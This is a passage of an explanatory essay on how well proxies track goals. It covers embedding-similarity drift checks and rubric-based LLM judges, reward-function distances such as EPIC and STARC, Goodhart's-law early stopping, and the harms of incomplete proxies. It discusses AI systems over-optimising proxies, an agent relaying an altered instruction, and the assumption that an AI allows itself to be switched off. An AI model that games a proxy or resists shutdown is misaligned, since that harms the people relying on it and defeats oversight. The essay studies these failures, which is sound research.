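Some encoders can separate reversals from paraphrases even when both have the same word overlap with the original. With overlap matched at about 0.72, the two strongest configurations in the audit reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90. Frias also found that, with overlap held fixed, a reversal moved the embedding further than a restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Tests that don't control for overlap therefore make encoders look much worse than they are.

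Frias made this mistake himself at first. In an early comparison, reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 cases, and he briefly treated this as a main result before noticing that the two groups differed in overlap.

Adeola's 0.42% has a similar problem. The faithful rewrites averaged 574 words, compared with about 116 for the originals and the altered copies, so wording and length both favoured the altered copy, which was the wrong choice. The figure is weak evidence of how well the encoder represents facts when length and wording are equal.

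However, real inputs may resemble the uncontrolled tests. If agents usually restate instructions freely and their errors are often small edits, then a check will have to compare exactly the pairs on which cosine does worst. This would explain why a better encoder did well on matched pairs but did not fix the drift guard.

The audit has considerable limits. Frias is its only author, one annotator labelled the pairs, and with 10 pairs per cell, most of the cells' confidence intervals include chance. One language model generated the texts, which are mostly short instructions about software and medicine. The "separately written" set was written by a model in an isolated session, not by an independent person. Only one deployed system went through the full audit. The results are good evidence that a similarity check can fail badly without its developers noticing, but only weak evidence of how often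 this happens.

Changing the formula while keeping the encoder probably won't solve the problem either. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders and seven datasets. Anisotropic embeddings vary mostly along a few directions, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine. On the nine anisotropic encoders, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with human labels by 0.055 on average. On the other ten, which include most of the encoders trained specifically for comparing texts, the gain was 0.001. The tasks measured general similarity and did not test negation, but the results suggest that the choice of formula matters little for a well-trained encoder.

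Some alternatives to cosine similarity produce the same ranking. One pipeline that Frias examined mapped embeddings of length 1 into a curved (hyperbolic) space before comparing them. Because every vector ends up at the same distance from the centre, the ranking is provably identical to cosine's.

### Checking items separately

A different approach is to ask specific questions about the two texts. Suppose the clinic tells its agent: "Do not send records to the contractor. You must delete the old copies within 30 days and log each deletion." The agent passes this on to another agent as: "Send records to the contractor. You should delete the old copies within 60 days." A checker could compare them item by item:

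| Item | Instruction | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity: may records go to the contractor? | No | Yes |
| Obligation: how binding is the deletion? | Must | Should |
| Quantity: what is the time limit? | 30 days | 60 days |
| Omission: must the agent log deletions? | Yes | Missing |

All four items fail, and each failure shows what to correct. A faithful restatement would pass all four however much the wording changed.

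Language models can do this kind of checking with a rubric, a list of criteria that a text should meet. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a medical benchmark, the grading model receives the clinical case, the response and one criterion at a time. For each criterion, it returns "true" or "false" with a short reason.

Two direct comparisons favour language-model judges over embeddings, although the judges gave one verdict per answer rather than checking a list of items. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested ways of detecting hallucinations, meaning claims that the source documents do not support, and set the threshold for similarity scores to catch about 95% of them. At that threshold, the scores wrongly flagged no faithful answers when the false answers came from other questions, but flagged every faithful answer when the false ones were plausible errors by ChatGPT. A GPT-4o-mini judge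 wrongly flagged 7% of faithful answers but caught only 67% of the hallucinations. With the threshold relaxed to catch the same 67%, the similarity scores still wrongly flagged about 78% of faithful answers.

Kersting and colleagues compared cosine similarity with a language-model judge on 160 human-labelled answers about US regulations. Cosine similarity to the closest passage had an AUROC of 0.685 for separating supported answers from unsupported or contradicted ones. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.986 on the 84.1% of answers where it gave a definite verdict. That figure probably overstates the judge's accuracy, because the same model had written the questions and the researchers had sampled the answers evenly across its earlier verdicts.

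AI judges with itemised rubrics often agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning, GPT-4.1 had an average kappa of 0.605 with two experts, whose kappa with each other was 0.589. *LexRubric* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.589 between an AI judge and three legal experts. *Health-SCORE* (2026) cites a much larger test by the HealthBench team, whose benchmark uses criteria written by physicians. Over 60,896 judgements, GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the physicians' average agreement in five of seven themes.

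Some studies report higher figures. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.852 between an LLM judge and physicians who sorted answers to patients' questions into the same four categories. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.76 over 664 rubric items, but its human annotators were two of the study's authors.

None of these figures comes from comparing an itemised judge with an embedding threshold on the same texts. The case for itemised judging over embeddings therefore depends on two separate findings, that judges do better than embeddings and that judges with rubrics agree fairly well with experts.

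Agreement is higher on some criteria than on others. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on the same cultural questions. The average correlation between judges and people was 88% of the correlation among the people on task quality, but 58% and 66% on two more subjective criteria. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found 78 to 84% agreement on whether a research plan addresses the requirements, but only 50 to 66% on whether its execution is clear. For single rubric items, the judges confirmed 89 to 98% of the violations that experts found, but rejected some items that the experts accepted. An evaluator who uses such a judge to approve outcomes should expect some false alarms.

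AI judges can agree poorly with experts even on a criterion that sounds objective, such as accuracy. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on German hospital texts. For summaries of nursing records, the models' chance-corrected agreement with experts was above 0.9 on whether a summary was comprehensible, but only 0.45 to 0.68 on whether it was accurate. In a separate task of finding clinically harmful errors, the best configuration caught 90% and the worst caught 13%. The paper concludes that these judges are not a safe substitute for experts. Judging accuracy means looking for any possible error, so a narrower question, such as whether the dose is the same, may be easier to answer reliably.

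Small models are a particular concern because hospitals often can't send patient data to outside companies and have to run a model themselves. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) used two language models, with 14 and 24 billion parameters, as judges. Each found only two of the nine hallucinations that experts had identified. The judges' scores correlated only weakly with embedding and word-overlap scores, and the researchers suggest using both the judges and these metrics for a first screening before experts review the summaries.

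Language models also have difficulty with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that models often give the same answer to a question and to its negated form. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), models were worse at detecting hallucinations in negated text and tended to label too much of it as false. A polarity item in a rubric therefore needs the same testing as a cosine threshold. Frias recommends using pairs with similar wording but opposite decisions, and pairs with different wording but the same decision, written by someone other than the check's developers.

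## The angle between an intended objective and a proxy

When evaluators compare the profiles of a goal and an outcome, the cosine depends partly on the scales they choose. But the angle between two vectors has an exact meaning in two settings, both of which compare the intended objective with a proxy rather than a single outcome. In the economics of incentives, the angle determines how much value an employer loses by paying for an imperfect measure. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, the angle limits how much of the intended reward the system can lose by pursuing a different reward.

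### Paying for an imperfect measure

Employers often can't pay for exactly what they want because nobody can define it precisely enough for a court to check, so they pay for a measure such as test scores instead. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes such measures by their distortion and risk. Distortion is the angle between the vector f, which lists how much extra effort on each task adds to the true value, and the vector g, which lists how much the same effort adds to the measure. Risk is the influence of chance on the measure.

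Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, use a version of this model that takes only a little algebra to solve. A worker puts effort a = (a₁, …, aₙ) into n tasks, at a personal cost of half the sum of the squared efforts. The employer gains f·a and pays a fixed wage plus α for every point on the measure, which is g·a. Leaving chance aside for now, the solution has three steps:

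1. The worker maximises αg·a − |a|²/2, which gives a = αg. The measure therefore sets the mix of effort and the incentive α sets the amount.
2. The total surplus, which is the value produced minus the cost of the effort, is αf·g − α²|g|²/2. The fixed wage only determines how the two sides divide it.
3. The surplus is largest when α = f·g/|g|². It then equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²), or ½|f|²cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g.

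If the employer could pay for true value directly, the worker would choose a = f and the surplus would be ½|f|². Paying on the imperfect measure therefore yields a fraction cos²θ of that surplus, which is 81% when cos θ is 0.9 and 25% when it is 0.5.

Take the manager from earlier, and suppose that a unit of effort is worth 3 if it goes into reports and 4 if it goes into summaries, while the measure credits 2 and 1. The cosine is 0.894, so the best achievable share is 80%:

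| Payment | Effort (reports, summaries) | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure, α = 1 | (2, 1) | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 60% |
| Measure, α = 2 | (4, 2) | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Measure, α = 4 | (8, 4) | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| True value | (3, 4) | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 100% |

The share equals cosine squared only if the employer picks the best incentive. Doubling that incentive reduces the surplus to zero at any angle, and any further increase makes it negative.

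A cosine of 0.9 between a proxy and a goal does not mean that training an AI on the proxy will achieve 81% of the goal. The worker stops at a moderate effort because the cost of effort rises with its square. A training process that simply maximises a proxy has no such cost, and nobody tunes α to the best value.

The model also assumes that effort has linear effects. If the clinic values effort on all five dimensions equally and its measure ignores confidentiality, the cosine is again 0.894 and the share 80%. Under this assumption, the clinic loses only the benefit that effort on confidentiality would have brought. If neglecting confidentiality leads to a leak that destroys the value of everything else, f is not a fixed list of numbers and the 80% no longer applies.

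### Noise, unequal costs and other pressures

Chance makes the worker's pay uncertain, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. The best incentive becomes

α = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

where r measures the dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the measure. The share of surplus becomes cos²θ × |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²). If rσ² is 5 in the manager's case, the share falls from 80% to 40%. A precise but somewhat distorted measure can therefore be better than a noisy one that is perfectly aligned. The reverse is also possible, which according to Kaarbøe and Olsen is one of the puzzles that Baker's framework helps to explain: organisations sometimes give little weight to very precise measures.

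The angle also depends on the units of effort, but here the worker's costs determine which units to use. In *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, Thiele (2007) lets tasks differ in difficulty, so that effort aᵢ on task i costs ψᵢaᵢ²/2. The cosine-squared result still holds if we first divide each vector's entry for task i by √ψᵢ.

Unequal effort costs can change which measure is best. With equal costs, the manager's measure secures 80% and a measure that counts only summaries secures 64%. If effort on reports costs four times as much, the manager's measure secures 83% and the summaries-only measure secures 88%. As Thiele points out, the same set of measures can rank differently for different workers. A proxy that suits one AI system could likewise be a poor choice for another that finds different tasks easy.

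Kaarbøe and Olsen mainly study workers who care about their careers as well as their pay. In their example, a school runs standardised tests but does not pay teachers for the results. Teachers still have a reason to teach to the test, because good scores suggest talent and can lead to a higher salary later.

When several such pressures act at once, making the paid measure more accurate can reduce the surplus. For example, if the hope of promotion already pushes workers towards one aspect of quality, paying for quantity alone may produce a better mix than paying for the mix the employer wants. The angle of a single measure is therefore a reliable guide only if no other pressure acts on the worker.

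### Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to every transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected return is the average total reward it collects, with the reward at each later step multiplied by another factor of γ, a number below 1. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

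*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that the straight-line distance between two reward functions, computed from lists of all their values, is a misleading measure of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates a huge distance but leaves the order of all policies the same. If the rewards in one copy of a function are multiplied by a tiny positive number and those in another copy by a tiny negative number, the distance between the copies is almost zero, but they rank the policies in opposite orders.

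Another harmless change is potential shaping. A designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the clinic's designer gives the state "half the records moved" a potential of 10 and every other state 0. An agent that enters this state gains 9. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 10, which is discounted to 9. If it stays forever, it loses 1 on every step, which adds up to 9 after discounting. The agent gains nothing overall from the bonus, so the best policies stay the same even though many entries in the reward function have changed.

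Designers can also move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. If an attempted transfer succeeds half the time, a reward of 1 for every attempt is equivalent to a reward of 2 for every success. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if they differ only by positive rescaling, shaping and this kind of redistribution. A useful measure of distance between reward functions should therefore ignore all three.

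### EPIC

Researchers usually test a learned reward function by training a policy on it and observing the policy's behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training may fail even though the reward function is good, and that the policy may behave well by luck even though the reward function is wrong. For example, if a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system learns to prefer A to C and C to B, it will still go to A. If A later becomes unavailable, it will go to C, the user's least favourite.

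They therefore propose a distance that needs no training, which they call EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first replaces each reward function R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over random states S and S′ and a random action A. Raising the potential of state s lowers the first term, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The same happens for s′. All shaped versions of a reward function therefore have the same standard version.

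EPIC then samples many transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution" and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard versions. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance D is 0 for a correlation of 1, 0.224 for 0.9, 0.707 for 0 and 1 for −1. The standard versions of the reward functions average zero over the sample when it uses the same distributions of states and actions as the formula for C(R). In that case, the correlation is also the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and D is half the straight-line distance between them after rescaling both to length 1. Unlike 1 − cos, D satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two reward functions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. An evaluator can therefore compare many reward functions with one easily obtained stand-in for the true reward, then add the stand-in's own distance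 from the true reward to get an upper limit on each function's distance from it.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, which is the true return lost by using the policy that is best for the proxy instead of the one that is best for the true reward:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function. The constant K depends on how well the coverage distribution matches the transitions that the two best policies actually make. If one of them often makes a transition that the sample rarely includes, K is large. With a uniform sample, K can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions.

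This bound can be loose. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, where γ is 0.95, ‖R‖ is 1 and no single reward exceeds 1 in size, returns lie between −20 and 20, so regret can't exceed 40. With the largest possible K, 40,000, the bound falls below 40 only if D is under about three in a million. Even in the ideal case where K is 1, D has to be below 0.125, which requires a correlation above 0.969. The theorem guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it gives little assurance at the distances people usually measure.

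The bound covers environments with different dynamics, including untested ones, as long as the states, actions and γ are the same. The tradeoff is that a large EPIC distance does not imply a large regret. Gleave and colleagues imagine an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same return there, so regret is always zero, however far apart the reward functions are.

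### STARC

Skalse, Gleave and colleagues fix one environment and seek guarantees in both directions. Each of their STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison) metrics reduces two reward functions to standard versions, removing redistribution as well as shaping, then divides each version by its size and measures the distance between the results.

They use two definitions. Write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under reward functions R₁ and R₂, and call the gap between the highest and lowest possible J₁ the range of J₁. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

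J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (range of J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

So if R₁ is the intended reward and R₂ the proxy, a small distance limits the damage from any change of policy that doesn't lower the expected proxy reward, not only the damage from the final policy. A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for every pair of reward functions, some change that doesn't lower expected reward under R₂ reduces J₁ by at least L × (range of J₁) × d. The definition has an extra condition for reward functions that give every policy the same expected reward. With a complete distance, a large value means that serious damage is possible.

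All STARC metrics are sound and complete, and any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors.

EPIC has neither property. Its bound on the loss is relative to the size of the true reward function instead of the range of returns, and the size can be very large when the range is very small. Suppose two reward functions agree on thousands of transitions that never happen in the clinic's system and disagree on the few that do. EPIC's coverage distribution includes the impossible transitions, so the correlation may be close to 1 even if the proxy favors the wrong choice in every real decision. EPIC also lacks completeness, because it can give a positive distance to two reward functions that order all policies identically.

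This is consistent with the theorem of Gleave and colleagues, and the *STARC* paper proves a more general version of it. The two papers differ on which loss matters. I would side with the *STARC* paper when the environment is known, since a loss of 1 is serious if the most anyone could gain is 1.1. EPIC still has an advantage for a developer who doesn't know where the system will run, because a STARC distance applies only to the environment it was computed for.

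The researchers also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, and a comparable STARC metric's was 0.856. A small technical change, measuring size and distance differently, lowered the correlation for EPIC's standard versions to 0.052. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls STARC's improvement marginal and regards the need for wide coverage as EPIC's main practical weakness.

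In larger environments, evaluators have to estimate the distances from samples. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.897 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the real distance is 0. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.378 for a random reward function and 1.706 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates were in the right order, so they could be used to rank candidate proxies, but a bound calculated from 0.897 would have been uninformative.

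### Policies as points in a shape

An angle appears because a reward function can be treated as a direction. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. When rewards depend only on the state and the action, the policy's expected return is the dot product of this list and the list of rewards. The best policy is therefore the one whose occupancy measure lies furthest in the direction of the rewards.

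The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that never choose at random. The angle is measured between the intended and proxy rewards after removing any part perpendicular to the space containing the polytope, since that part adds the same amount to every policy's return. Every STARC metric agrees with this angle up to constant factors.

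The constants depend on the polytope's proportions. Suppose the polytope is a rectangle 10 units wide and 1 unit high, and the true reward is height. A proxy tilted six degrees to the right has a cosine of 0.995 with the true reward. Moving from the top left corner to the bottom right corner raises this proxy slightly but takes the true reward from its maximum to its minimum. In a square, the proxy would have to tilt more than 45 degrees, a cosine below 0.707, for the same move to raise it.

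In general, for angles up to 90 degrees, the loss as a share of the range is at most sin θ times the ratio of the polytope's longest diameter to its height in the direction of the true reward. A cosine of 0.995 therefore guarantees a small loss in environments where this ratio is small, but almost nothing where it is large.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use this picture to explain why optimising a proxy often helps at first and then does harm. They consider steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and expect most training methods to follow a roughly similar path.

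Inside the polytope, the path runs straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it turns and follows the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, but this new direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose someone wants to walk north but follows a faulty compass that points north-east. In open country, every step takes the walker further north. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs from slightly north of west to slightly south of east. Following the wall east is progress according to the compass, but it takes the walker gradually south.

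On flat ground, the walker moves south only if the direction taken along the wall lies between due east and south-east, a span of 45 degrees. If the compass were off by only 5 degrees, the span would be 5 degrees, and at the same wall the walker would turn west and keep moving north. A small angle makes moving south less likely but does not rule it out.

The true reward also becomes more likely to fall as training goes on. Under steepest ascent, each new stretch of the path gains less proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before, so its angle with the proxy is closer to 90 degrees. A direction that barely raises the proxy reward can more easily lower the true reward.

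### Stopping before the fall

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose a developer is confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. The step can't lower the true reward unless that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop at the first step where

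(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖R₁‖

where R₁ is the proxy reward after the same projection, and the distance is between occupancy measures. For the walker whose compass may be 45 degrees off, the threshold is 71% of the fastest possible gain. Following the wall gains only 57%, so the walker stops there.

If the gain per unit of distance keeps falling during training, this stopping point gives the best guaranteed result among the policies along the path. Otherwise, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents a decline in the intended objective. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

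The researchers tested this in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each run, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. That frequency depends on the mix of angles generated, so it is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail this way. The experiments do show that the pattern arises easily, even when no one designs a proxy to fail.

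The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44% of reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. The rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within θ of the proxy would decrease, even if most would still rise, so it makes sense mainly where a fall would be much worse than a mediocre result.

A developer also needs to know θ, which the researchers could compute only because they had written both reward functions. They suggest estimating it from how the proxy was learned, or from a limited number of expert judgements about the true reward. The guarantee requires a firm upper limit on θ, and such an estimate is unlikely to provide one.

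### Recent uses, and reward models for language

Most recent work with these distances is on simulated robots and similar control tasks, where researchers know the true reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends the distances for cases when the true reward is known. For example, *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses EPIC to check rewards that a system has inferred from demonstrations.

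*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports EPIC distances of 0.47 to 0.54 between its learned rewards and hand-written ones on four simulated manipulation tasks. By the formula above, these distances correspond to correlations of only 0.56 to 0.42. One competing method scored about 0.70 on every task, which means its rewards had almost no correlation with the hand-written ones. Without the conversion, a reader could mistake 0.70 for partial agreement.

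Language models can also write reward functions as code and revise them over several rounds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites EPIC distances as evidence that later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms instead of changing the function's structure. The paper also notes that a reward function can be faithful to the goal and still be difficult to learn from, for instance if it gives a reward only when the task is complete. A distance between reward functions does not measure this difficulty.

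The same paper shows that the reference reward may itself be a poor proxy. On simulated humanoid walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but two of the paper's authors judged that all nine moved unnaturally. In another simulation, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A learned reward at zero distance from that reference would have the same fault.

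Reward models for language differ from these cases because they usually score a whole answer to a prompt, and developers train them on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change the usual training loss or the ranking of the answers. The constant for each prompt is therefore arbitrary, much like potential shaping.

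Suppose each of two prompts has two answers with true rewards of 0 and 1, and a reward model gives them 0 and 1 on the first prompt but 10 and 11 on the second. The correlation over all four answers is 0.10, but it is 1 after each prompt's average is subtracted. Anyone who computes a correlation or cosine between reward models should first remove these per-prompt offsets.

Differences in scale are harder to remove. Developers usually train with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Razin and colleagues note that researchers commonly normalise reward models to account for overall differences in scale. But *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that rescaling the rewards for individual prompts changes the balance between reward and penalty unless the penalty changes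 with it. If a distance ignored scale separately for each prompt, it would be zero between two reward models that differed only in those scales, even though training with them would produce different language models.

Coverage is also a much bigger problem for language. There are so many possible answers that any sample misses nearly all of them, and training may push the model towards answers that are rare or absent in the sample. This makes K enormous in the EPIC bound, so a high correlation on sampled answers guarantees almost nothing about the answers the trained model will give.

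Nobody has the true reward function for most uses of language models, so a proxy's distance from it can't be measured. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models with each other instead. If several models trained with different methods or data end up close together, they are more likely to be right, because they reached similar results independently. That independence is doubtful when reward models share a base model or learn from the same people's preferences, since they can easily make the same mistakes.

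## What happens when a close proxy is optimised

A measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or AI systems optimise it, which is known as Goodhart's law. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives the example of a university department that counts publications because it wants good research. At first, efforts to raise the count also improve the research. But time is limited, so researchers eventually start submitting variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

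This can happen even if the proxy and the goal agreed closely beforehand, because optimisation changes which cases occur. People normally check a proxy on cases that already exist, such as the answers a model gives today. Optimisation selects the cases where the proxy is highest, which may be rare or missing among those checked.

### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that include only some of the things people care about. In its model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a lowest possible value, or floor. People's utility, meaning the value they place on a state, rises with every attribute. The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L. A cost function, which also rises with every attribute, limits which states are feasible, so at some point increasing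 one attribute means reducing another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. This limit represents users' finite attention and the finite space on the screen. The best feasible state is 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20.

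Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy is highest when these two are √50 ≈ 7.07 each and the other two attributes are 0, which gives a utility of only 14.1.

The proxy may still be useful at first. Suppose the system starts with little revenue and plenty of diversity, and gradually shifts resources from one pair of attributes to the other:

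| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The last step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers utility by 12%. Near the proxy's maximum, a small gain in revenue requires a large cut in diversity, which the proxy does not measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if optimisation settles at some state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there. If one of those attributes were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources, and using them to increase an attribute in the proxy would raise the proxy's value. The state would therefore not have been the proxy's maximum.

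Scoring several dimensions separately does not help if the list omits one that matters. If the clinic's checklist covers completeness, accuracy, punctuality and cost, an agent that fully optimises those four scores will spend nothing on confidentiality, as in outcome A. This assumes that confidentiality competes with the other four for money or time. If protecting the records took neither, the agent would have no reason to neglect or protect them.

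The second theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit. The first, compactness, roughly means that for any level of utility, going far enough in any direction leads to states that either cost too much or fall below that level. This is true, for example, if each attribute adds less and less utility for its cost, along with some technical assumptions. The second condition is that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Given compactness, for any level of utility, however terrible, there is a floor low enough that optimising the proxy reduces utility to that level. Without compactness, this is not guaranteed for every incomplete proxy.

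### When an omission does harm

Neth objects that the real floors may not be low. He considers two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y), where utility is x + y and the proxy counts only x. Neither can fall below 0, and a state is feasible if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Utility is highest, at 6.64, when happiness and beauty are both about 3.32. The proxy is highest when happiness is about 4.25 and beauty is 0, which gives a utility of 4.25. If the world starts with 3 of each, optimising the proxy lowers utility from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, even though the example satisfies compactness. If beauty could fall as low as −10, the same optimisation would add another 0.07 of happiness and lower utility to −5.7. The theorem covers this last case but doesn't show whether our situation is like it.

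Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below 0, every feasible state has a utility of at least 0, and the set of feasible states is unbounded because the cost function lets attributes fall without limit. But proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth squeezes the utility in his example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states. Compactness then fails, but optimising the proxy still leads to the same corner.

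Leaving something out of a proxy can also be harmless. Suppose x + y can't exceed 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. Moving a unit of resources from x to y always raises utility by 1, so utility and the proxy are both highest when all 5 units go to y.

Neth therefore proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. The proxy's maximum is then never the best state.
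- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

In Neth's example, Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 of each feature, because no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25. It doesn't hold if the world starts with 2 of each.

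I think Actual Balance is the more useful condition in practice, because people can often judge whether it holds without writing down a utility function. The clinic only has to ask whether a migration that leaked every record could be better than keeping the old system, however fast, cheap and complete the migration was. If the answer is no, and the old system keeps the records at least partly private, then an agent that fully optimises a checklist that omits confidentiality will leave the clinic worse off.

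Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the content example, a state with no diversity and 5.77 of each other attribute has a utility of 17.3, which is higher than the starting utility of 16. Removing well-being instead of diversity gives the same utility, so Actual Balance does not hold. Optimising the proxy still lowers utility to 14.1, because it removes both diversity and well-being.

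Neth also suggests comparing the harm with the utility lost in avoiding it. In his example, the state that maximises the proxy has a true utility 2.40 lower than the best feasible state. It would be worthwhile for people to discover their true utility function and optimise that instead if doing so reduced utility by less than 2.40. All these results concern the end of the optimisation process, and they don't show how soon a proxy starts doing harm.

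### Making do with an incomplete proxy

One solution is to have the agent keep constant every attribute the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain in utility. But the designer has to protect many attributes without knowing what they are.

They also suggest updating the proxy as the world changes. The sensitivity of an attribute is how much utility it adds per unit of resources. At the start of the content example, revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Near any state, a proxy built from the most sensitive attributes is certain to raise utility, as long as the agent doesn't waste resources. In the table above, all four sensitivities become equal when every attribute reaches 5. A designer who withdrew the proxy at that point would get the full 20.

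Neth points out that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on utility, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests assuming only that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse overall, and can stop the optimisation if things get worse. His approach resembles the early stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, but relies on people noticing a decline instead of on a known angle. It also assumes that the AI system will let people switch it off.

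### Proxies that cover everything

A proxy can fail even if it includes every attribute that people care about. One model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) has an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people but trades them off at different rates. Optimisation then leads somewhere on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. The paper proves that if the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to the frontier state that people like least. In its example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

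Suppose the proxy in the content example gives revenue a weight of 10 and the other three attributes a weight of 1 each. Optimising it gives about 9.85 for revenue and 0.99 for each of the others, with a utility of 12.8. This is worse than the 14.1 from the proxy that ignores two attributes. For any weighted sum in this example, the final utility is 20 times the cosine of the angle between the proxy's weights and the true ones. The cosine is 0.640 for the proxy that favours revenue and 0.707 for the one that ignores two attributes. This rule depends on the resource limit being a sphere.

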